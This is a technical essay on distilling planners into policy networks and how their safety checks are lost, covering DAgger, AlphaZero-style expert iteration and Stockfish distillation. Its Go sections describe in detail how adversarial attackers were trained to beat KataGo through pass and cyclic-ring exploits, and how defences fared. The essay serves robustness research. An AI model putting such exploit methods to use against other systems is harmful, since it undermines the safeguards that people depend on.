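# What happens to a planner's safety checks when it is distilled into a policy network

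## What a planner checks and what a trained network copies

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a planner is a procedure that picks an action at run time by computing and comparing the consequences of several possible actions. Chess programs that search through future moves and route finders in navigation devices are planners. A policy network is a neural network that also picks actions, but without comparing their consequences. It maps a situation directly to an action, or to probabilities over actions, in one pass. Engineers often make a policy network from a planner by running the planner on many situations, recording its choices, and training a network to give the same answers. This is a case of distillation, which means training one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

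Distilling a planner into a network is attractive because the network is faster. A planner repeats its computation at every decision, while a network is trained once and then gives approximate answers with little computation, which researchers call amortization. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from a statistical model of images. Solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds, and a trained network produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

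Many planners rank actions and also run checks, which are tests that can reject an action however well it ranks. A distilled network doesn't run these checks and learns only statistical patterns in the choices that passed them. Engineers have distilled planners into networks for Go programs, aircraft collision avoidance, industrial controllers and language models. The effect on safety depends a good deal on the kind of check and on where the network operates.

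### Three kinds of check

For example, a delivery van 3 metres tall might have a navigation device. The state, s, consists of the van's position, the time of day and the traffic. The actions are the turns available at the next junction. A policy is any rule that assigns an action to every state, and the horizon is the number of decisions in a journey. The device's model, M, is a road map and a traffic forecast. The device uses M to compute a value, Q(s,a), for each turn a, which is the total reward expected from taking that turn and driving sensibly afterwards. If reward means minutes saved, the turn with the highest Q lies on the quickest route.

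A constraint is a condition that every chosen action or resulting state must meet, even if meeting it lowers the reward. For example, the device must avoid bridges lower than the van, though the quickest route may run under one. Pessimism means judging an action by its worst outcome over a set of models or disturbances that the planner cannot rule out. If the van has a ferry to catch, the device might compare routes by their slowest plausible journey times instead of their average ones. Verification means testing a proposed action by further computation. The device could trace the road beyond a turn to check whether it ends in a lane too narrow to reverse out of, much as a chess program searches for an opponent's reply that refutes a move.

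All three fit one formula:

plan(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s,a) among those with c(s,a,M) ≤ 0

The function c is positive when an action fails the check. For the bridge, c is the van's height minus the lowest clearance on the road ahead. For pessimism, M is a set of models and c is the largest shortfall under any of them. (Some pessimistic planners have no threshold and rank actions by worst-case value, so the minimum over models is part of Q.) For verification, c is 1 if the extra search finds a refutation and 0 otherwise.

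### What the training data leave out

The student trains on pairs (s, plan(s)), each consisting of a state and the planner's choice in that state. Training adjusts the network's weights until its output π(s) matches plan(s) on as many pairs as possible. The planner used c and M to produce the labels, but neither is part of π or an input to it. Amos calls such a network fully amortized because it maps the problem to a solution without access to the objective. A semi-amortized model has access to the objective, usually by running some optimization steps when it is used.

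A label also records only the winning action. Suppose the planner turns right at a junction. The training pair is the same whether the left turn was two minutes slower or led to a bridge with 2.8 metres of clearance. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the student gives to the teacher's action, so the penalty is the same whether the remaining probability falls on a slow road or a low bridge.

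Designers can build some simple constraints into the network. If steering commands must lie between −1 and 1, a squashing function on the output, such as the hyperbolic tangent, keeps them in that range in every state, including states not seen in training. Amos describes this as a projection onto the permitted set and extends it to more complicated sets. But the turns permitted for a tall van depend on its location and the map. An output layer that enforced the bridge rule would need the map at run time, which would reintroduce the planner's check.

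For any distilled planner, then, there are three separate questions to ask.

1. Does the student obey the check in situations that the teacher visited? Training bears directly on these, and a test on held-out records can measure the result.
2. Does it obey the check elsewhere? No label covers those states, and the student's own mistakes lead to them.
3. Does it respond when the constraint or the model changes, or when no safe action exists? A roof rack changes one number in the planner's c, and the next route allows for it. The student has no input through which the new height could enter, unless its designers provided one and varied it in training. If every road out is too low, the planner finds that no action passes. It can then stop, or switch to a fallback, a safe action or controller held ready for when a check fails or cannot be completed. A student trained only on turns outputs a turn.

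### Why average agreement is a poor guide

Developers commonly score a student by how often it agrees with its teacher. Suppose a log contains 10,000 states, and in 100 of them the constraint removes the action the planner would otherwise have taken. A student that agrees with the planner in 99.5% of all states disagrees in 50. If all 50 are among the 100, the student is wrong in half of those states. Another student with the same overall score, but with errors spread evenly over the log, would be wrong in fewer than one of the 100 on average.

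More generally, if the constraint matters in a share p of states and the student disagrees with the planner in a share ε of all states, the student's error rate where the constraint matters can be as high as ε/p, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, overall agreement alone guarantees an error rate below 1% in those states only if it exceeds 99.99%.

There is some reason to expect the bad end of the range, because the states that matter are rare in the data and the right answer in them differs from the right answer in similar-looking places without a bridge. A student that had learned the quickest routes perfectly and nothing about bridges would score 99%. But a disagreement isn't necessarily a violation, since the student may have picked a different road that is also safe. The sensible measure is the number of violations in the states where the check changed the planner's choice, which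 developers can count if the planner logs its rejections.

### Compounding error and DAgger

An agreement score also evaluates each decision separately. A van on the road operates in a closed loop, where each action changes the situation the controller faces next, so errors can build up. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard account. The student departs from its teacher somewhere, because the network is too small to reproduce every choice or because the demonstrations do not cover every case. This leads to a less familiar state, where the student is less accurate, so it drifts further. For example, a missed turn can put the van on side streets that none of the planner's routes used.

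*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on this effect. Let ε be the student's error rate in the states that the teacher visits, let T be the number of steps, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. The student's expected total penalty then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the chance of at least one departure from the teacher's choices during a run is at most Tε, and a departure can spoil at most T steps. If errors did not influence one another, a journey of 100 junctions with ε = 0.005 would average half an error, but the bound allows an extra penalty of 50. In some problems the penalty does grow with the square of T, so the bound's dependence on T can't be improved in general.

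The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first trains on a record of the teacher acting. Then the student acts, alone or with the teacher making some of the decisions, and the teacher labels every state reached with the action it would have chosen there. The student retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε now measures error on the states reached during collection, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

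One of the paper's experiments distils a planner that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner could read the simulator's internal state and simulate exactly what its button presses would lead to, while the student set four buttons based on features of the screen image. After training on the planner's own play, the student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its play included no examples of getting over an obstacle from right beside it, and collecting more of that play did not help. Under DAgger, the student reached those positions and the planner labelled them with the buttons it would press. The student's average progress rose to about 3,000 units, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

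The factor u deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many safety checks exist to prevent the mistakes that make it large. It is small when the teacher can recover from the student's mistake, such as a wrong turn. If a van gets stuck under a bridge, the teacher can't recover, so u is as large as T and the guarantee is quadratic in T again. DAgger also assumes that the planner can label every state the student reaches, but it can't label a state where no safe action is left. DAgger helps the student in unfamiliar states, but it doesn't give the student access to c or M, so it doesn't help when a constraint changes.

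Students in current systems also drift away from their teachers. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software, with a 30-billion-parameter model as teacher. They measured how far the smaller student's probabilities were from the teacher's in contexts the student had reached. When the student trained only on the teacher's runs, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. When the training runs mixed student and teacher turns, as in DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

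On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the smaller student solved 27.3% of issues with DAgger and 22.9% without it, while the larger solved 29.8% and 23.4%. A rival method, in which the student acted alone from the start and the teacher scored its output, reached only 23.4% with the smaller student. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak early runs that ended in useless states, so labelling the student's own states is apparently not enough when those states are useless. These figures measure only success rates, so a student could improve on them while breaking a rule more often.

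### When the quadratic growth does not occur

The quadratic bound long counted as a property of plain imitation as such. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it depends on how the student trains and on what the student can represent. Until their first disagreement, student and teacher pass through the same states. The chance that a run contains any disagreement is therefore the same whether one measures it on the teacher's runs or on the student's. The older analysis bounded the error per step and multiplied by the horizon to get at this chance. Training with the logarithmic loss, which fits the probability of whole recorded runs, controls it directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's shortfall in reward is then at most

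8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward, n the number of demonstrated runs and |Π| the number of policies the student could represent. The horizon enters only through R. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the horizon and the growth is linear.

The formula can be applied to safety checks by assigning a run a reward of 1 if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. A planner whose check always works scores 1 every time, and the formula then gives an upper bound on the student's chance of any violation during a run, however long the run is. More demonstrations lower that bound, but never to zero.

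The result requires that the teacher be deterministic, that one set of weights serve all time steps, and that the student be able to represent a policy that matches the teacher exactly. The dependence on the square of the horizon returns if each step has a separate policy, and it can return if the teacher randomizes. The first two conditions often hold, because a planner that always takes the best permitted action is deterministic and one network normally serves every step. The third is doubtful, because a small network that copies a long search, or that receives less information than the planner had, may be unable to match the teacher exactly.

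In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the student network cannot fully represent its teacher. They give the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They compare the trained student with the best one its architecture allows. For any training objective that adds up losses step by step, including those of online methods such as DAgger, the guaranteed bound on the gap between the two grows in proportion to the horizon. Methods that avoid this exist in principle but need impractical amounts of computation.

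Experiments point the same way. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, distilled teachers that saw the full physical state of simulated walking bodies into students that received only a few recent observations. As they lengthened the task from 50 to 450 steps, the students' shortfall grew strongly under plain imitation and less under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the student could represent its teacher. Song and colleagues infer that this mismatch, more than any shortage of data, may be what makes errors compound. The inference rests on a comparison between two separate sets of experiments, so it is suggestive and no more. (Continuous actions such as steering angles are a harder case: the error can grow as fast as 2 to the power of the horizon, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral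 Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential growth.)

### Direct and amortized optimization

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) sorts learning algorithms by whether they optimize afresh for each state, as a planner does, or learn a function from states to answers, as a policy network does. Beren Millidge later called these direct and amortized optimization and argued that they raise different safety problems. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it did before, so its safety depends almost entirely on the objective it maximizes. An amortized optimizer generalizes from solutions in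 its training data. Its behaviour should stay near those solutions, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly. Millidge concluded that amortized systems are probably safer.

That conclusion only partly applies to a distilled planner. Distillation removes the search that might have found a strange and dangerous action, but it also removes the computation that would have rejected one.

Millidge largely accepts the objection that real systems mix planners and trained networks, and he expects advanced AI to be a hybrid. The 2020 paper treats "plan or policy" and "iterative or amortised" as separate choices that designers can combine. Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), adds that amortized estimates are generally worse than iterative ones, and that combining the two methods can work better than using either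 alone. In expert iteration, a training loop common in game programs, search improves on a network's choices and the network then trains to imitate the improved choices. A network might also do some search within its own layers. Millidge thought that current architectures made this difficult, but critics replied that nobody knows enough about what such a search requires to be confident of that.

In *Control as Hybrid Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) combined a network with a planner. The network proposes a sequence of actions together with a measure of its uncertainty, and the planner refines the proposal. In a small navigation task, the planner dominated early in training, when the network's proposals were vague. By the end, the proposals were precise and the planner changed almost nothing. Tschantz and colleagues suggest saving computation by ending planning early once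 the network's uncertainty falls below a threshold.

Skipping planning wherever the network is confident would be reasonable if planning only refined the action. If planning also included the check, the same rule would skip the check too, and a confident network can still be wrong. The van's student could be very sure of the quickest road in exactly the 1% of states where a bridge crosses it. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each check is direct or amortized than to ask this of the hybrid as a whole. The answer depends on whether the check's computation still runs before the system acts.

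## Expert iteration and Go programs with the search switched off

The strongest programs for the board game Go combine a policy network with a search through possible continuations, and the network learns by imitating the search. A user can switch the search off and let the network play alone, which allows a direct comparison between a planner and its distilled copy.

### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A search program is the teacher and a neural network is the student, and each round has four steps.

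1. The current student plays games against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The teacher searches from each position and records how it rates the possible moves.
3. A new student trains to reproduce those ratings.
4. The search program takes the new student as its guide, which makes it a stronger teacher for the next round.

The fourth step sets expert iteration apart from ordinary distillation. Without it, and with the data from all rounds pooled, the procedure is DAgger.

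The teacher was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the game from the current position in many short passes, usually called visits. On each visit, the program follows the moves that look best so far, adds one new position at the end of the line, and estimates how good that position is. It then adds the estimate to a running average for each move along the line. After the last visit, the program plays the move it visited most.

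Anthony and colleagues compared training a student on the move the search chose with training it on each move's share of the search's visits. If 5,200 of 10,000 visits go to one move and 4,700 to another, the second kind of label gives them 0.52 and 0.47. The two students predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for chosen moves and 47.7% for visit shares, but the student trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. (A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.) Anthony and colleagues explain that training on visit shares penalizes a wrong guess only lightly when two moves are about equally good, so the student becomes more accurate where the choice matters.

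Visit shares therefore preserve differences among the rejected moves, which a label recording only the chosen move would lose. A move that was nearly chosen gets a large share, and a move that the search refuted gets a small one. However, a small share can also mean that the search barely explored the move, and the share doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The Hex student played very well on average. After training on three more batches of positions collected with DAgger, it won 87 of 162 games, without searching, against the 10,000-visit search that had taught it. That teacher was fairly weak because it evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. When the student's policy guided the same search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games.

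### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known example of expert iteration. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes this training loop in detail. The network has two outputs. The policy, p, gives a probability for each move, and the value, v, estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At the end of each visit, the search evaluates the new position with v instead of playing random moves.

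At every position s in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

This is the PUCT rule. Q(s,a) is the average of the value estimates collected so far below the move, and P(s,a), the prior, is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s,a) counts the visits that took the move, and C is a constant. The part after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

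AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. For each position it stores the visit shares, π, and the final result, z. The network then trains to minimize

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The sum over moves is the cross-entropy between the visit shares and the network's policy. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. After each update, the new network guides the search in the next games.

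AlphaZero trains on positions from games played with the search on, whereas in the 2017 algorithm the Hex student played its games without search and the teacher then labelled the positions. An AlphaZero network playing without search can therefore drift into positions that the searching program would have avoided, as can any student trained only on its teacher's runs. AlphaZero's training positions also have limited variety because every game starts from the opening position and the program randomizes its moves only in the first few turns. Trudeau and Bowling started some training games from stored positions further into the game. On Connect Four and a small Go board, their version learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero.

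### Search as a check on moves

At the opponent's turns, the PUCT rule favors the moves that are best for the opponent. The search therefore looks for replies that refute a move, which makes it a form of verification. Suppose a move has had 100 visits with an average value of 0.3, and the best alternative has an average of 0.1. The search then finds a reply that captures a large group of stones, and every further visit returns −0.9. After 20 such visits, the move's average is (30 − 18)/120 = 0.1. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the search now turns to the alternative.

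This kind of verification has no threshold. A refutation lowers a move's Q instead of removing the move, and the program avoids it because another move ends up with more visits. The refuted move still keeps the visits it has already received. If it has 120 of the 800 visits in a search, its label is 120/800, and the student is trained to give it a probability of 15%.

Two parts of the check don't depend on the network. The rules of the game determine which positions can follow, and the program uses the actual score when a line reaches the end of the game. It evaluates all other lines with the network's own value estimate.

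### How the student's errors return to the teacher

In AlphaZero, the student network supplies the priors and value estimates that the search uses, so its errors affect the next round of checking. By contrast, a navigation device checks bridge heights against a map, which a student's errors can't change.

Suppose C is 1.5, the search has 800 visits, and the network gives some move a prior of 0.0001. If no visit has taken the move, its bonus at the end of the search is

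1.5 × 0.0001 × √800 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.004

An unvisited move also needs a provisional Q, because the network has not yet evaluated the position after it. AlphaZero starts at 0. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains in the same style, starts from the average value of the current position and subtracts a penalty. If the move is as good as the current favourite but its provisional value is 0.1 too low, a bonus of 0.004 cannot close the gap, and the search never examines the move. Closing the gap would take more than 440,000 visits.

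The move's label is then 0 out of 800. Training on that label lowers the move's probability further in the next student, so the next search is even less likely to consider it. The same can happen to an opponent's reply that refutes a move. The search then misses the refutation, and the unsound move keeps its good rating.

AlphaZero partly remedies this in training games by mixing random noise into the priors of the moves available in the current position. In the example, the move's prior would only have to rise slightly above 0.0024, so noise will sometimes bring the move into the search. But the noise applies only to the first move of each line, so an opponent's reply further down gets none until a game reaches the position where the opponent could play it.

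Errors in the value estimates also feed back into the search that trains the network. Trudeau and Bowling note that the search improves on the network's policy only as long as those estimates are accurate enough. Value training also has far fewer independent labels than policy training. A game of 200 moves yields 200 different policy labels but only one result, which serves as the value label for all 200 positions.

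### What the network loses in average strength

In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) measured how much playing strength an 800-visit tree search adds to several Hex networks. On a 9×9 board, search added 481 Elo points to a network from early in training, 244 to one from halfway through the same run and 171 to the final one, so the benefit shrank as the network improved. Networks trained with AlphaZero's method gained 123 points on the 9×9 board and 269 on a 13×13 board, which correspond to expected scores of about 67% and 82% for the version with search. These figures probably understate how much strength is lost without search, because the tournaments included every possible first move and many of those decide the game early.

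The loss is much larger in Go. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's strongest network at the time, playing without search, was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, on a scale where the best human player had 3,845. A search of 8 visits added about 325 points, and a search of 512 visits added about 1,762, enough to put the program far above any human. These estimates are rough because they rely on comparisons between several programs.

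Elo ratings come from games against ordinary opponents. Like agreement scores, they can hide failures in positions that such opponents seldom produce, even when the network plays at professional level and is a good copy by most standards.

### Networks whose policy and value disagree

AlphaZero's loss function rewards an accurate policy and an accurate value separately, but doesn't require them to be consistent. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found that they often contradict each other. In one tic-tac-toe position, the network's policy favoured a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. Tic-tac-toe is small enough that the researchers could compare the value output with the true result in every legal position. The trained program played perfectly with its search on, but some of its value estimates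 were badly wrong, mostly in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues built a second policy from the value output. It looks one move ahead and gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of the resulting position. They then compared AlphaZero's usual policy with this one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, equal to 0 when they are identical.

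Larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers searched for positions where a trained program's value estimate was far off. They had the program play 100,000 games against itself, forced it to choose its least favoured move, and collected the endgame positions with large errors. This produced 10,241 positions for tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, with an average divergence of 1.41, and 52,768 for Connect Four, with an average of 0.975.

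These figures somewhat overstate the contradiction. Values lie between −1 and 1, so a policy proportional to e^v can never concentrate very strongly on one move. If one move out of seven wins, the other six lose, and every value estimate is correct, the value-based policy gives the winning move a probability of only 55%. A policy that correctly gives that move 100% would have a divergence of 0.59 from the value-based policy, even though the two outputs agree completely about the position.

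The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. During self-play, the program sometimes picks its move with the value-based policy instead of the search, so both outputs have to produce sensible play. The program also rotates, mirrors or colour-swaps each position, finds the version whose value estimate differs most from the original's, and adds it to the training data. On the collected positions, the divergence fell to 0.327 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.425 in Connect Four. The average squared error of the value estimates fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. That is an improvement, but both errors are still above 1, the error a network would have in won and lost positions if it predicted a draw everywhere.

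Another experiment suggests that better coverage of the game doesn't eliminate the disagreement between policy and value. A version of AlphaZero that started its tic-tac-toe games from random positions covered the whole game and made very few large value errors, but its policy and value still disagreed more than those of VISA-VIS. While the search is running, value estimates can correct a wrong policy, and good priors can steer the search away from positions with wrong values. A network that plays alone uses only its policy, so neither correction is available.

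### When the teacher is wrong

A student network can't inherit a check that its teacher performs badly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. In Connect Four, the program chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time over 60 full games and 58.9% of the time in positions reached by random moves. On a 10×11 Chomp board, the figures were 47.4% and 40%.

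They also found that wrong play can produce wrong training data. In 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that the solver classed as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to punish the earlier mistake. In training, such a win gives the value network the label 1 for a position whose true value is −1, so an opponent with the same weaknesses can confirm an error.

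Kong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the solver's moves. In full games, the share of optimal moves rose to 84.9% in Connect Four and reached 100% on the 10×11 Chomp board. On that Chomp board, the share was only 82.9% (29 of 35) in positions reached by random moves, so the perfect play did not fully carry over to positions outside the usual course of the game. The method also requires an exact solver, which does not exist for Go.

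### An attack that a little search defeats

Wang and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo in order to find positions it handles badly. These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They learned much as AlphaZero does, except that each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves.

An attacker that searches has to predict KataGo's replies, and the researchers used two main methods. A-MCTS-S draws the replies directly from KataGo's policy network, which is accurate when KataGo plays without search. A-MCTS-R runs a complete KataGo search for each reply, so it remains accurate when KataGo searches, but this multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

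The first attacker, called the pass-adversary, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the network without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs. Against KataGo, it secures one corner and leaves weak stones scattered over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far ahead. KataGo's network then passes without capturing those stones. The attacker passes too, which ends the game, and the remaining stones prevent KataGo from counting the area around them as territory.

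In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the pass-adversary still won 88% of games with A-MCTS-R but only 15% with A-MCTS-S, so much of the apparent protection at 8 visits came from the attacker's poor predictions of KataGo's replies. At 16 visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8% of games, and poor predictions can't explain that result because A-MCTS-R still modelled the search correctly. From 32 visits on, the attacker could not exploit KataGo at all. However, the attacker had trained only against the network without search, and a retrained version might have kept winning against somewhat more search.

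So little search is probably enough because the refutation is short. KataGo passes, the opponent passes, and the game is over. The search then uses the real score instead of the network's estimate, so it doesn't matter how wrong the estimate is.

Much cruder attacks also succeeded against networks playing without search. An older KataGo network, the strongest of its size, lost every such game to a program that played random legal moves. When the network searched with only 4 visits, it was much harder to beat. The newer network resisted random play better, but as black it lost 45% of its games to a program that played random moves near the edge of the board. Both networks had trained on the results of search over millions of games, but neither had reliably learned when it was safe to pass.

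### The objection about scoring rules

Some observers suggested that KataGo had played like a human. At the end of a game of Go, people normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A human in KataGo's position might well pass, and would win under that convention.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Their matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a rule set for computer Go that allows automatic scoring. The network receives the current rules as part of its input. KataGo's developer estimated that rules of this kind made up between a few percent and 20% of its training data, and no other configuration was more common. KataGo has optional features for more human-like passing, but the researchers had switched them off.

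The objection does make the failure look less alarming, since a human referee would have awarded KataGo most of these games. It matters less for the comparison between planner and network, because the rules were the same in both conditions and KataGo followed them correctly with 32 visits but not without search.

The researchers also tried to repair the fault with a constraint outside the network, which forbids KataGo to pass until its only legal moves are inside territory that the opponent can never take. With this rule, the pass-adversary lost all 1,600 test games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before. But the rule created a new weakness because it also forbids passing during a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so passing can be the right choice. Another attacker learned to set up such standoffs, and it consistently beat the constrained KataGo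 but lost to the original.

### An attack that survives heavy search

When the researchers repeated their training against the constrained KataGo, they got a different attacker, the cyclic adversary. It leads KataGo to build a chain of stones in a closed ring, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. Human players can see the danger many moves ahead, and a near-beginner on the research team beat the cyclic adversary.

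The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the constrained network without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each. KataGo needs only a few hundred visits per move to be stronger than any human, and ten million take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

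A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat a leading KataGo program on a public server in 14 of 15 games. The expert also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. The same strategy worked against Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

More visits help so little because they mostly add evaluations from the same network. KataGo's value output usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A search that stops before that point therefore averages thousands of estimates that are all wrong in the same direction, and averaging removes errors only if they differ. The priors make this worse because a network that rates the ring as safe is unlikely to give a high prior to a move that rescues it, or to the opponent's moves that capture it.

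The search can still correct the estimate if it gets close enough to the capture for the network to recognize it. In 25 games that the attacker won against a heavily searching KataGo, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. If one visit in ten took the right move at each of eight steps, only one visit in 100 million would reach the end of the line. This calculation is rough, because real searches redistribute their visits as they evaluate more positions, but it suggests why even ten million visits may not be enough.

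Wang and colleagues tested this directly by giving KataGo more search in positions where it had made the losing mistake. Ten positions came from games against an earlier version of the attacker. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. In five other positions, from games that the final attacker had won against a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move every time with a billion visits. The final attacker had trained against searches of up to 131,072 visits, and the traps in its games were about two moves deeper than in games against lighter search. An opponent that learns can apparently set traps too deep for a given search to detect.

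The two attacks therefore show different kinds of failure. In the passing games, the planner's check worked, but the distilled network had lost it. In the cyclic games, the planner's check also failed, so switching search back on restores only part of the protection.

### Training the defence into the network

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting some of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings in them. By May 2023 the network could handle the original cyclic adversary even without search, winning 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Distillation can thus put the right response to a known attack into a network's weights. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

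In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then ran a larger study of three defences. The first was Wu's continued training on hand-made positions. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences.

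| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
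| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment gives the clearest evidence about what training can put into a network, and the defence KataGo learned worked reliably only with some search, even against known attacks. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time with 256 visits. With 16 visits or more, it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. At extremely low visit counts, it remained vulnerable to attackers it had trained against.

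KataGo's training against the old attacks did not carry over smoothly to new ones, even though, to a human, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program.

The vision transformer tested Wu's suggestion that the weakness arises because convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether stones are safe, which fails on large groups. The transformer also lost to cyclic attacks. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may learn a faulty way of judging groups and never face an opponent that exploits it. The lost Connect Four positions that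 turned into wins in the 2026 study are a small-scale example of how that can happen, though they don't show that it happened in KataGo.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, but the network failed to use that information. High visit counts weaken this attack more than they weaken the cyclic ones. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, one commenter suggested that the newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. That would fit the deeper traps in the earlier cyclic games, but nobody has tested it on the gift attack.

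The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. The separately trained attacker that beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks in that experiment took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that generating many different attacks with less computation might eventually produce a robust program, as might training against a varied population of opponents. The last network they tested, from May 2024, still lost more than half its games to the larger ring at a search setting far beyond what it needs to beat any human.

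## A chess network that moves without searching

In Go, the student network guides the search that produces its training targets, so its errors can end up in those targets. Chess researchers have also distilled Stockfish, a planner that works independently of its student. Stockfish usually wins computer chess tournaments, and it searches millions of positions before it moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without any search.

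### Distilling Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues took about 530 million positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

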